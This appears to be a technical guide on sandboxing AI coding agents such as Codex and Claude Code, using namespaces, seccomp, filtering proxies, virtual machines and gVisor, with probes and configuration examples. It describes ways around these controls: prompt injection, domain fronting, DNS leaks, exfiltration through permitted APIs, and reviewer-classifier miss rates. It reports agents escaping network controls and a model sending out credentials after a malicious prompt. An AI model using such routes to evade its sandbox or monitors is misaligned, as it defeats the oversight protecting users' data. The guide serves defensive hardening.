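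An empty network namespace already blocks outside connections, so the filter is partly a backup in case the namespace fails. It can also stop connections that the namespace doesn't affect. Codex mounts the whole disk, so the socket files of local services are visible under `/run`, and a filter that refuses `connect` altogether blocks access to those services. Such a filter also stops tests from connecting to a web server they have started themselves, which an empty namespace alone would permit.

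Codex has a command for trying out its sandbox, and Alice can use it for four harmless checks:

```
cd ~/work/app
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile :workspace touch ~/probe
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile :workspace touch .git/probe
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile :workspace \
  systemctl --user list-units
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile :workspace python3 -c \
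  'import socket; socket.create_connection(("1.1.1.1", 443), 5)'
```

Both `touch` commands should fail with "Read-only file system". The `systemctl` command should fail too. If it prints a list of services, commands in the sandbox can reach Alice's service manager. The connection should fail with "Operation not permitted" if the filter stopped it, or "Network is unreachable" if only the namespace did.

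### Files that other programs act on later

Because an unconfined program may later run a file that a sandboxed command wrote, or read it as configuration, Codex protects three directories inside a writable project:

- `.git` contains the git hooks. In some projects it is a small file that points to a directory elsewhere, and Codex then protects that directory too.
- `.codex` contains the project's settings for Codex. A changed setting could loosen the limits of the next session or add an MCP server for Codex to start.
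- `.agents` contains material that agents load, such as instructions for recurring tasks.

In March 2026, OpenAI extended the write protection to cover a `.codex` directory that doesn't exist yet. On Linux, the helper mounts `/dev/null` at the missing path so that nothing can create a directory there.

Since version 0.169.0, `codex exec`, the command for runs without a user present, ignores a project's configuration and MCP servers unless someone has marked the directory as trusted. This helps protect Alice from a repository that was already hostile when she downloaded it, which write protection can't do.

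Protecting the three directories meets only part of NVIDIA's third mandatory control. The tests can still alter `.venv/bin/activate`, the tasks that a code editor runs when it opens the project, and instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`. Alice can make these read-only in a custom profile, because a rule for a narrower path overrides the rule for the directory above it.

### Why OpenAI replaced Landlock

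*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes the earlier design of Codex's Linux sandbox, in which Landlock restricted file access and seccomp blocked the network. The design changed partly because Landlock could not keep `.git` read-only inside a writable project.

On 4 February 2026, OpenAI added bubblewrap as an option that was off by default. The engineer wanted a more uniform way to isolate files, with read-only directories inside writable ones, and finer control over the network. In a notice inviting users to try it, OpenAI promised stronger controls "than Landlock alone", such as protection for `.git` and `.codex`. The notice appears in the code change that made bubblewrap the default. OpenAI made that change on 11 March 2026 and released it in version 0.115.0.

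The new default failed at first on some Ubuntu machines, where the AppArmor profile for bwrap didn't cover the copy inside Codex. OpenAI changed Codex to prefer the installed bwrap, but some older versions lacked an option that Codex used. Returning to Landlock would have avoided the error, but OpenAI noted that this "weakens the default Linux sandbox" and made Codex work with the older versions instead.

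Users can still select the old design with `features.use_legacy_landlock = true`. Codex applies it only to policies that the old design can express, and uses bubblewrap for the rest. The setting is useful where an administrator forbids user namespaces, but Alice should repeat the four checks after turning it on.

### Installing packages on Alice's machine

The tests run in `workspace-write` mode with no further settings, unless they need a local server. The package installation fails because network access is off. Alice can allow it in three ways.

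The user can approve a request from Codex to run `pip install` outside the sandbox. Approval takes a few seconds, but the build scripts of every package then run with the user's full permissions and unrestricted network access.

She can turn on `network_access` for the sandbox. The build scripts then can't write outside the project and the temporary directories, but they can still read her SSH keys and send them anywhere, so this option is hardly better for a command that runs code from strangers.

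The safest of the three is to turn on the network together with Codex's own proxy and a list of permitted domains. She can do this for a single session:

```
codex \
  -c 'sandbox_workspace_write.network_access=true' \
  -c 'features.network_proxy.enabled=true' \
  -c 'features.network_proxy.domains={ "pypi.org" = "allow",
      "files.pythonhosted.org" = "allow" }'
```

Both settings are necessary because the proxy alone doesn't turn the network on, and network access without the proxy is unrestricted. On Linux, the command stays in an empty network namespace, and a relay inside the sandbox passes its traffic to the proxy. The seccomp filter has to allow internet sockets in this mode, since pip uses one to reach the relay, but it blocks new local sockets.

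By default, the proxy refuses connections to the machine itself and to private networks, even if a permitted domain name resolves to an address there. OpenAI describes its DNS lookup check as best effort and recommends additional network controls against hostile DNS servers. A build script can still read most of the disk, so a profile that denies access to private directories is still useful.

### Two phases in the cloud

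Codex can also run tasks in containers OpenAI manages, away from Alice's machine. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets Alice has configured, so that it can install dependencies. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless she has enabled internet access.

| | Setup | Agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's command | `pip install` | `pytest` |
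| Network | on | off by default |
| Configured secrets | available | removed |
| Who chooses the commands | Alice, in advance | the model |

The two example commands fit this design well. The installation runs before the model has read anything that could contain injected instructions. When the model later runs pytest, the packages are already installed and the tests can't connect to anything. If the agent needs another package during the task, it can add a line to `requirements.txt`, but Alice has to run the setup again or allow internet access.

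The setup phase is the weak point because code from strangers' packages runs with access to both the network and the secrets. A hostile build script could send a secret out immediately, or save a copy to a file that would still be readable when the agent starts work, after the original has been removed. Alice's packages come from a public registry, so she doesn't need to configure any secrets. For a private registry, she should supply a credential that can only download packages.

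### The settings OpenAI uses itself

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company configures Codex for its own developers. Administrators set requirements that users can't override. These allow `read-only` and `workspace-write` but not full access, and limit web searches to OpenAI's stored index instead of live pages.

The network policy allows expected domains, including OpenAI's own, and blocks others, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com. Unfamiliar domains require approval. Codex stores login data in the operating system's keyring and logs prompts, approval decisions, command results and the proxy's decisions. When security software reports something suspicious on a developer's machine, an AI agent uses these logs to work out what the user and Codex were trying to do, and passes its analysis to the security team.

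Some of the published settings favour convenience, so Alice should review them before copying them. One makes all of `~/development` writable, so a test in one project can change another project's code. According to OpenAI's documentation, `.git` is protected at the top level of each writable directory, so this protection would not cover the git hooks of projects in its subdirectories. Listing individual projects as writable is safer. Another setting, `allow_local_binding`, lets commands connect to local and private addresses, which may include a developer's databases.

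OpenAI also lets certain commands run outside the sandbox without approval. This is one of its rules:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["kubectl", ["get", "describe", "logs"]],
    decision = "allow",
    justification = "Allows Kubernetes resource inspection for debugging.",
)
```

`kubectl` controls Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. The rule checks only the beginning of the command, and `kubectl get` can also display stored passwords to the model if the developer's account has permission to read them. A rule of this kind is safe only if every possible continuation of the command is harmless, or if the account running it has few rights.

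### The reviewer as part of the boundary

Approval requests keep a strict sandbox usable. When a command fails for lack of access, Alice can grant an exception so the work can continue. Without this option, many developers would choose full access from the start. But an approved command runs without any of the sandbox's limits, so the safety of her files depends on whether she judged the request correctly.

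That judgement rests mostly on the command's text, which can be misleading. For example, `git commit` has to write to `.git`, so it can't run inside the sandbox, and Alice will probably approve it as routine. Git then runs the project's hooks with her full rights. The hooks themselves are protected, but many call a test or formatting script elsewhere in the project, which the agent may have changed. She can avoid this by reviewing the changes and committing them herself.

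Codex also does not meet two of NVIDIA's controls, because it lets a user approve a type of action for the whole session and lets an approved command write to `.git` and `.codex`.

OpenAI addresses the interruptions with automatic review, which it uses internally. A second agent receives the planned action and its recent context, and checks for data theft, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destruction. It can approve low- and medium-risk actions. It can approve high-risk actions only if the user has sufficiently authorised them, and it always refuses critical-risk ones. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

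An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, and refusing when in doubt is the right default. But the reviewer is still a model judging text, and the context it receives may contain the same injected instructions that misled the first model. OpenAI's account of its internal use gives no figures for how often the reviewer approves something harmful. The release notes for version 0.167.0 mention a type of rule that always requires fresh approval from a person. That is the better choice for commands that publish code or change a live system.

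Alice's two commands need no exceptions if she installs the packages first, in a session with the proxy. She can then leave the network off and give the agent these settings for the rest of its work:

```
sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"
approval_policy = "never"
```

The agent can edit the code and run the tests any number of times. If it needs another package or a commit, it has to include the request in its answer, and Alice can deal with the request after reading the changes.

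## Claude Code: network access through a filtering proxy

A package installation needs to reach only one or two servers, but bubblewrap can only allow all network access or none. Claude Code filters by domain name instead. On Linux, it runs each shell command in a bubblewrap sandbox with no network connection, and an egress proxy outside the sandbox makes the permitted connections for the command. Claude Code's sandbox uses this proxy by default, while Codex offers a similar one as an option.

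The sandbox is off by default. Alice turns it on by typing `/sandbox` in a session or by setting `sandbox.enabled` in a settings file. She also needs the packages `bubblewrap` and `socat`. `socat` passes data between two connections.

### One request from pip install

Suppose that the model runs `.venv/bin/python -m pip install --no-cache-dir -r requirements.txt`. Anthropic's documentation of October 2026 and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that announced the sandbox, describe the parts of the route. A request passes through them like this:

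1. Claude Code sets `HTTPS_PROXY` and related environment variables for the command. They point to an address on the sandbox's own loopback device.
2. pip reads the variable and sends a short request to that address, `CONNECT pypi.org:443`.
3. A relay, `socat`, receives the request and passes it through a socket file to the proxy on the host. Socket files were a weakness in the earlier examples, but here one of them is the deliberate opening.
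4. The proxy compares `pypi.org` with the lists of denied and allowed domains.
5. If the domain is allowed, the proxy looks up its address and connects. If the domain is denied, the proxy refuses. If it is on neither list, the command usually waits while Claude Code asks Alice.
6. Once the connection is open, pip sets up encryption with PyPI and asks for the list of available files. The proxy copies the encrypted data in both directions.

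pip then repeats the process for `files.pythonhosted.org`, where PyPI keeps the packages themselves.

The environment variables only give programs the proxy's address. A hostile build script can ignore them, but its network namespace has no other route out. On a machine with ordinary network access, the proxy would control only the programs that used it.

Some legitimate programs also ignore the variables. Most database drivers, plain `ssh` and anything that uses UDP can't connect even to an allowed domain. They fail with "Network is unreachable" or a name lookup error, while a program that uses the proxy gets an HTTP 403 error when its domain isn't allowed. Alice can tell from the error whether adding a domain would help.

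### Decisions about a new domain

The allowlist starts empty, so the first installation triggers a question. If Alice answers "Yes", every later command in the session can reach the domain. If she answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a permission rule for future sessions. The saved rule also covers WebFetch, the agent's tool for reading web pages.

Auto mode, in which a classifier (a second model) reviews the agent's actions, grants network access more narrowly. The model lists the domains that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Its approval applies only to that command and ends when the command finishes. For example, a test command run after an installation can't reach the package registry unless the model requests access again and the classifier approves.

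In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code doesn't ask about unlisted domains, so commands can reach any domain that isn't explicitly denied. With `strictAllowlist`, the proxy blocks unlisted domains in every mode. The setting has no effect in a repository's own settings files, so Alice has to put it in her user settings or pass it on the command line.

### What the proxy can see of encrypted traffic

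pip's connection to PyPI uses TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. The proxy doesn't need to decrypt it to apply a domain list, because pip names the domain in its `CONNECT` request before encryption starts. The proxy can also measure how much data passes and when. Everything else is hidden from it:

| | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and port | visible | visible |
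| Amount and timing of data | visible | visible |
| Path, for example which package | hidden | visible |
| Download or upload | hidden, though the amounts give a hint | visible |
| Passwords and tokens | hidden | visible |
| Contents | hidden | visible |

The program in the sandbox supplies the domain name that the proxy checks, and that program may be hostile. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to name an allowed site and reach a different one on the same content delivery network, a technique called domain fronting. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can't detect the mismatch.

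To decrypt pip's traffic, the proxy has to impersonate PyPI. It presents pip with its own certificate for `pypi.org` and opens a second encrypted connection to the real PyPI. It can then read each request, check it and pass it on. pip accepts this only if it trusts the certificate authority that signed the proxy's certificate, so someone has to install that authority's public certificate inside the sandbox. The authority's private key must stay outside the sandbox, or a command could use it to impersonate any website to other programs that trust the authority.

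A proxy that decrypted traffic could allow downloads from the registry and refuse uploads. But it would also handle every password in readable form, so a flaw in it would be more serious. Programs that accept only one certificate would stop working.

Claude Code's own proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, makes it do so, but only to insert credentials into requests, not to filter their contents. To filter contents, Alice has to run her own proxy and set `httpProxyPort` and `socksProxyPort` to its ports. Her proxy then does all the filtering for the traffic it receives, since Claude Code's domain lists and prompts no longer apply to that traffic. She should set both ports, because if she sets only one, commands can still use either her proxy or the built-in one and so bypass the stricter of the two.

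### Name lookups

Before connecting to a domain, a computer sends a query to a name server to get the domain's address. This query can leak data, because name servers pass it along until it reaches the one responsible for the domain, and whoever runs that server can read the full name. A program that is allowed to look up any name can therefore send short messages by putting them in the names, without connecting to a forbidden site.

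In Claude Code's sandbox, commands such as pip can't reach a name server directly. They send the domain name to the proxy, which looks up the address only if the domain is on the allowlist, so nobody outside learns about a refused name.

The proxy also checks the address an allowed name resolves to, because whoever controls the domain can point it at any address, including one on Alice's own machine. Except for `localhost`, it refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, such as the loopback address or the address from which cloud machines fetch their credentials. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to any address an allowed name resolved to.

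The check doesn't cover private networks. If an allowed name resolves to 10.20.0.8 in Alice's office, the proxy still connects, which an office package mirror needs. Docker's proxy for agent sandboxes blocks private networks by default, even when a hostname resolves to a private address, unless the user has explicitly allowed that name. This protects the office network better, but Docker's default policy permits all other traffic, so the user's data is less protected than with Claude Code.

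One way around the proxy remains on some machines. Claude Code leaves most of the disk readable, so the socket files of local services, including systemd's name-lookup service, may be visible to a command. An optional seccomp filter blocks such sockets. If it is missing, the `/sandbox` panel shows a "Dependencies" tab, and this command installs it:

```
npm install -g @anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime
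```

Alice should treat the filter as required, because her service manager's socket may be visible too.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues that filesystem and network limits each fail without the other. If the network is open, a command can send out any key it can read. If `~/.bashrc` is writable, a command can add code to it that sends the key when Alice next opens a terminal, where the proxy doesn't filter traffic.

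The same reasoning applies to every exception. Allowing writes to a directory of programs or access to Docker's socket can let commands bypass the domain list. Allowing a broad domain can turn a harmless read permission into a leak. Claude Code's `filesystem.disabled` setting turns off the file limits and keeps the network limits, but Anthropic advises this only for work that the user trusts not to extend its own access, a condition that AI-generated commands rarely meet.

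*How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 in which a tester tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The model sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by blocking the connection or keeping the credentials unreadable.

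### Fewer questions and tired reviewers

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code required users to approve most commands. Anthropic introduced the sandbox partly because people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Two of Anthropic's figures are often useful in this debate, but both are weaker than they look.

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. It didn't say how many people used the sandbox, for how long or for what kind of work, and its own engineers may not be typical. Part of the reduction is by design, because in auto-allow mode Claude Code approves most sandboxed commands automatically. The figure shows that most commands fit within the sandbox's limits, but it doesn't measure how much harm those limits prevented.

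In May 2026, Anthropic reported usage data showing that users had approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. It presents this as evidence that people pay less attention as the prompts add up. But most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. To measure fatigue, Anthropic would have to report how often users approved harmful requests, and whether that share rose during a long day.

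In the same data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the overall direction of the work rather than each request. That helps against a model that strays from the task, but a build script can send out a file before anyone could react.

Auto mode also makes mistakes. Anthropic reports that its classifier stops about 83% of actions that go beyond the model's task and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because the classifier misses the remaining 17% or so, Anthropic describes it as an addition to a sandbox.

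The permission prompts that remain after sandboxing matter more than the ones it removed, because they concern commands that would run outside the sandbox and connections to new domains. Alice can answer most of them in advance through her settings.

### Defaults that Alice should change

Several of Claude Code's defaults favour convenience:

| Default | What changes it |
|---|---|
| Commands can read most of the disk, including SSH keys and cloud credentials | `denyRead`, or `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` |
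| Commands inherit environment variables, including any passwords in them | entries under `sandbox.credentials` |
| If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it | `failIfUnavailable` |
| The model may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox | `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to `false` |

The third default is the most dangerous, because a missing package removes every limit. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* said that Claude Code shows a warning when this happens. The October documentation no longer mentions a warning, and one wouldn't help an agent that works unattended. With `failIfUnavailable` set, Claude Code exits at startup instead.

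The retry normally needs approval, but a permission rule that matches the command also approves the retry. If Alice has allowed all commands that start with `pip install`, a failed installation can run again with her full rights without prompting her.

Writing is more tightly controlled. Commands can write to the project, a private temporary directory and any directories Alice has added. Within these, Claude Code blocks writes to its own settings, the files that define hooks and MCP servers, the settings of two common code editors, and `hooks` and `config` inside `.git`. This list is longer than Codex's. It also leaves the rest of `.git` writable, so `git commit` works inside the sandbox, and any hook it triggers also runs there. The list doesn't include `.venv/bin/activate`.

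These user settings, in `~/.claude/settings.json`, suit the test run:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(~/.aws/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["~/work/app"]
    }
  }
}
```

Commands can now read the project but nothing else in Alice's home directory, and no domain is open. For the installation, she saves a second file as `~/install.json`:

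```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/work/app/src", "~/work/app/tests",
                   "~/work/app/.git"]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["pypi.org:443", "files.pythonhosted.org:443"]
    }
  }
}
```

She then starts one session with it:

```
claude --settings ~/install.json
```

Claude Code merges the lists from both files, and if two read rules overlap, the one for the narrower path applies. Build scripts can reach the registry but can't read the source code or its history. An entry without a port number opens every port on that host. When the installation finishes, Alice ends the session and starts an ordinary one for the tests.

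Two harmless probes check the network limits in the ordinary session. Alice has to ask the model to run them, because commands that she types herself at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox:

```
python3 -c 'import socket; socket.create_connection(("1.1.1.1", 443), 5)'
curl -I https://example.com
```

The Python line ignores the proxy and should fail with "Network is unreachable". `curl` uses the proxy, so it should trigger a question or receive a 403 error.

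### Containers, and tools outside the sandbox

bubblewrap often can't mount a new `/proc` inside a container. The setting `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` gets around this by showing commands the container's existing `/proc`, which reveals information about other processes. Anthropic says that this considerably weakens the sandbox and recommends it only where the container already provides the isolation that the user needs.

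Even at its strictest, the sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. MCP servers and hooks run as separate programs with Alice's full access.

A `denyRead` entry stops shell commands from reading an SSH key, but it doesn't stop the built-in Read tool. A model that follows injected instructions could read the key with that tool and write its contents into a command or a web address. The settings above therefore also contain `Read` rules under `permissions`, which Claude Code applies to the Read tool and adds to the sandbox's own rules. WebFetch also needs its own permission rules, because `allowedDomains` doesn't limit it.

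Anthropic considers the per-command sandbox insufficient for unattended work. It suggests running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime (`srt`). `srt` is a separate program that applies the same kind of limits to a whole process. Each option also confines tools, hooks and local MCP servers.

The wider boundary gives every command in the sandbox the access that the agent needs. The agent must contact its model and save its settings, so `srt` has to allow `api.anthropic.com` and writes to `~/.claude`. On Linux, `srt` also lists the files to protect only at launch, so it doesn't cover a repository that a command creates later. Anthropic advises blocking writes to its configuration files and reviewing the writable directories after each unattended run.

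### Credentials that stay outside

Some tasks need a password or token. If the sandbox contains it, every program there can copy it. A proxy outside the sandbox can instead hold the real credential and add it to approved requests.

Claude Code on the web does this for git. Each session runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* says that the user's GitHub credentials never enter it. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes the limits that the proxy applies. When the agent runs `git push`:

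1. The git client sends its request to the proxy with a substitute credential made for this purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the substitute and checks that the push goes to the session's current branch.
3. It replaces the substitute with Alice's real GitHub token and forwards the request.

A hostile test could copy the substitute but not the token. It also couldn't overwrite the main branch, even if Alice's token permits that. It could still push bad code to the session's branch, so Alice has to review the branch before merging it. The proxy allows GitHub API requests only for the session's repositories.

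Other secrets don't get this protection. Cloud sessions have no store for them, and any command can read the environment variables that Alice configures. Anthropic advises against putting credentials there.

On Alice's own machine, Claude Code can mask a credential. The command receives a random placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real value when a request goes to a permitted host. The proxy must decrypt the request to replace the placeholder inside it. Each credential's entry should list its hosts under `injectHosts`. Otherwise the proxy inserts the real value into requests to every allowed domain.

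Masking a registry token prevents a build script from stealing it, but the script can still send requests that the proxy will authenticate with the token. If the token can publish packages, so can the script. A download-only token is therefore still the better choice.

### What a permitted service lends to a command

A domain list restricts which sites a command can connect to, but not what it can do through them. For example, a permitted code-hosting site stores files for anyone who registers, and a permitted service that fetches web pages on request can contact sites that the proxy would have blocked.

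An outside report about Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, showed that files could leave through Anthropic's own permitted API into a stranger's account. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token. It now calls an allowlist entry a "capability grant" because the entry permits every function that the domain offers.

The default allowlist for cloud sessions has more than 150 entries, including PyPI's domains, GitHub and `*.amazonaws.com`. The last covers storage that anyone, including an attacker, can rent from Amazon. The list saves Alice from configuring each package manager, but it isn't the narrow allowlist that NVIDIA calls for. For a narrower one, she can select the "Custom" level and enter the two PyPI domains.

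The "None" level still allows some connections. Git traffic goes through its own proxy, requests to Anthropic's API still work, and MCP connectors that Alice has enabled communicate through Anthropic's servers. She has to remove the connectors she doesn't need herself.

The proxy and the services behind it also have flaws. Prasakis writes that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a chain of vulnerabilities to get past the network controls and reach the internet. Anthropic found that established components such as seccomp held up across its products, while the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed.

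### Reducing that reach

The easiest defence is to allow fewer domains, for less time. Alice's installation needs access to two domains for a few minutes. Wildcards such as `*.example.com` can be risky because the domain's owner may let customers create their own subdomains.

An office package mirror reduces the list of allowed hosts to one. The mirror should refuse uploads, run on its own machine, and serve only a fixed set of reviewed packages. If it fetches any package on request, a command can indirectly use the mirror's internet connection, and a flaw in the mirror could widen that access. Maintaining the set takes work, and developers will have to wait for new packages to be reviewed.

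Where a service needs a login, the proxy should accept only a credential issued for the current session. Otherwise a command could use an attacker's account on the same service, as in the Cowork case. The proxy must decrypt traffic to check the credential, so the check is worthwhile mainly for services that accept uploads. The credential should expire with the session and grant only the permissions the task needs.

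Finally, someone has to update the proxy and read its logs. One update added the check for local addresses, and the next version of Claude Code stopped a repository's settings from turning the unsandboxed retry back on after a user had disabled it. Cloud sessions record the hostnames that commands request, and Alice can get a similar record on her own machine by using a custom proxy. A new hostname or an unusually large upload during a package installation is worth investigating. But a small upload to a permitted service looks like ordinary work in the log, so monitoring can't make up for a long allowlist.

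## Virtual machines: a separate kernel for the commands

Bubblewrap, Landlock and the local sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code rely on the host kernel having no exploitable flaws. In a virtual machine, a second kernel handles the command's system calls.

### How a virtual machine runs pytest

The operating system inside the machine is called the guest. A program on the host, the monitor, creates the machine and provides its devices. QEMU is a widely used monitor on Linux. Running pytest in a virtual machine takes four steps:

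1. The monitor opens `/dev/kvm`, through which the host's kernel offers the processor's built-in support for virtualization (VT-x on Intel, AMD-V on AMD). It also sets aside memory for the guest.
2. The processor switches to a guest mode and executes the guest kernel's instructions directly. It translates every memory address through a table that the host controls, so the guest can't address any other memory.
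3. The guest kernel mounts its disk and starts pytest. From then on, it handles pytest's system calls.
4. When the guest kernel needs something from outside, it leaves a request for a virtual device. The monitor, or a helper program beside it, carries out the request using ordinary system calls on the host.

Three virtual devices matter most for a sandbox:

| Device | What the guest can request | What happens on the host |
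|---|---|---|
| Disk | read or write a numbered block | the monitor reads or writes one image file |
| Network card | send a packet | the monitor forwards it, passes it to a proxy or drops it |
| Shared folder | open, read or write a named file | a file server opens the real file in a host directory |

The shared folder, which often uses a protocol called virtiofs, needs the most care. A hostile guest that writes garbage to its virtual disk damages only the image file, but in a shared folder the guest chooses file names that a program on the host then looks up. Anthropic warns that this program must resolve symbolic links before it checks a path, because a link inside the permitted folder can lead outside it.

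### What a hostile command can attack

A command in an ordinary container can make any of the host kernel's several hundred system calls except those a seccomp filter blocks. A flaw in any of the rest may let the command take over the host.

In a virtual machine, the same kernel flaw gives the command control of the guest. To get out of the guest, the command needs a second flaw, in the host's virtualization code, a virtual device, the file server or another service that the guest is allowed to contact. That is much less code than a whole kernel, but it still has bugs.

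In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (2026), Red Hat tested how much a second kernel helps by running the same coding agent in three set-ups: a small virtual machine, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which combines Landlock with a filtering proxy, and both together. Red Hat then tried two attacks on each set-up, sending secrets to an outside server and exploiting a known kernel flaw.

| | Sending out secrets | Kernel flaw |
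|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine only | succeeded | blocked |
| OpenShell only | blocked | succeeded |
| Both | blocked | blocked |

Red Hat sells one of the two products, and the test was small, with only two chosen attacks. But the result follows from the design, because a virtual machine without a network policy allows an upload of stolen keys as it would any other traffic.

### MicroVMs and gVisor

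A general-purpose monitor such as QEMU can imitate many kinds of hardware, including old disk controllers and graphics cards, and a guest might attack the code behind each one. Firecracker, the monitor that Amazon wrote for its cloud, offers little more than a disk, a network card, a serial console and a channel to the host. It also skips most of the start-up work of a normal PC. Prasakis notes that hosted sandboxes for agents, such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox, use microVMs too. Kata Containers puts a small virtual machine around each container, so developers can keep their container images.

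gVisor doesn't need a virtual machine. Its kernel is an ordinary program on the host that intercepts the command's system calls and handles most of them itself. When pytest asks for its process number, gVisor answers from its own records. When pytest opens a file, gVisor checks the request and may need the host's kernel to fetch the data. gVisor itself runs under a seccomp filter, so even a command that took it over could make only a limited set of calls to the host.

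On a machine with Docker and gVisor installed, the test run could look like this, where `app-packages` is an image that already contains Python and the project's packages:

```
docker run --rm --runtime=runsc --network=none \
  --user "$(id -u):$(id -g)" --memory 2g --pids-limit 256 \
  -v "$PWD:/work" -v "$PWD/.git:/work/.git:ro" -w /work \
  app-packages python -m pytest
```

`runsc` is gVisor's runtime. Without that option, Docker normally starts an ordinary container on the host's kernel. Because access to Docker amounts to root access, Alice should put the line in a fixed script that the agent can't edit, as she did for systemd-run.

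*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends gVisor or Kata Containers for agent-generated code. It notes that gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls. A test suite that opens thousands of small files is therefore likely to slow down more than one that mostly calculates. gVisor also lacks some Linux features, so a few programs fail. But it can run where the processor's virtualization support isn't available, as on many rented cloud machines.

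### The two commands in a disposable machine

For her own computer, Alice prepares a disk image once, `/srv/vm/base.qcow2`. It contains Linux, Python, git, an SSH server and a user who may shut the machine down, but no passwords or private keys. This script, which she starts in the project directory, then installs the packages and runs the tests:

```
#!/bin/sh -e
dir=$(mktemp -d /var/tmp/vm-XXXXXX)
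trap 'kill "$vm" 2>/dev/null || true; rm -r "$dir"' EXIT

start() {
  qemu-system-x86_64 -accel kvm -cpu host -smp 2 -m 2G -display none \
    -drive file="$dir/run.qcow2",format=qcow2,if=virtio \
    -nic "user,model=virtio-net-pci,restrict=on,hostfwd=tcp:127.0.0.1:2222-:22$1" &
  vm=$!
  until ssh vm true 2>/dev/null; do sleep 1; done
}

# A clean disk
qemu-img create -q -f qcow2 -F qcow2 -b /srv/vm/base.qcow2 "$dir/run.qcow2"

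# Installation: the only way out is the proxy
start ',guestfwd=tcp:10.0.2.100:3128-cmd:nc 127.0.0.1 3128'
scp -q requirements.txt vm:
ssh vm 'python3 -m venv venv && venv/bin/python -m pip install \
  --no-cache-dir --proxy http://10.0.2.100:3128 -r requirements.txt'
ssh vm sudo poweroff || true
wait "$vm"

# Tests: no way out
start
git archive HEAD | ssh vm 'mkdir app && tar -x -C app'
result=0
ssh vm 'cd app && git init -q && git add -A &&
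  ../venv/bin/python -m pytest' || result=$?

# Changes, for Alice to read
ssh vm 'cd app && git add -N . && git diff' | head -c 10M > ../changes.patch
exit "$result"
```

The new disk starts empty and stores only the guest's changes. Unchanged data is read from the base image, which is never modified. `-m 2G` and `-smp 2` cap the guest's memory and processors, and the size of the virtual disk limits how much a runaway test can write. The systemd-run example had no limit on disk use.

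`restrict=on` cuts the guest off from the host and the internet, with two exceptions. The `hostfwd` rule lets Alice's SSH client connect to the guest. During installation, the `guestfwd` rule lets the guest reach an egress proxy on the host that permits only the two PyPI domains. The guest can't send name lookups to an outside server, so the proxy does them instead.

`vm` is an entry in Alice's SSH configuration that points to port 2222 on her own machine. The entry should use a dedicated key and set `ForwardAgent no`, because with agent forwarding on, a hostile guest might be able to use her other keys while she is connected.

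During installation, the guest holds only `requirements.txt`. The script then shuts the machine down, which ends any process that a build script left running, and starts it again without the proxy. A hostile package may have altered the guest so that its code runs at boot. That code can now read the source, but it has no network connection. The script deletes the disk at the end, so the code can't keep a copy of the source to send out during the next installation.

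`git archive` sends only the last committed version of the project. It leaves out uncommitted changes and untracked files, which usually include `.env` and its passwords. Nothing in the guest can write to Alice's project. She receives a patch, reads it and applies it with `git apply`, which rejects patches that would write outside the project or into `.git`. `head` limits the patch's size so that a hostile guest can't fill her disk.

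Reinstalling everything for each run takes time. If the requirements rarely change, Alice can keep the disk from a trusted installation as the base for later tests.

She can confirm that the machine has its own kernel, and that the network is closed during the tests, with two harmless probes added after the second `start`:

```
ssh vm uname -r
ssh vm "python3 -c 'import socket; socket.create_connection((\"1.1.1.1\", 443), 5)'" || true
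```

The first command should print the guest kernel's version, which usually differs from what `uname -r` prints on the host. In an ordinary container, the two versions always match. The connection should fail.

Docker Sandboxes, a ready-made microVM product for agents, offers a similar procedure. According to Docker's *Architecture*, the `--clone` option gives the agent read-only access to the repository and a private clone inside the machine. Alice fetches the result through a git remote named after the sandbox, then deletes the machine with `sbx rm`. Until then, installed packages and other files survive every restart. Each machine also contains its own Docker engine, so tests that start containers don't need the host's Docker socket.

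### Where Anthropic uses each kind

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products, depending on whose machine is at risk and who supervises the agent:

| Product | Where code runs | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor, with files that last for one session |
| Claude Code | the developer's machine | bubblewrap on Linux |
| Claude Cowork | the office worker's machine | a full virtual machine |

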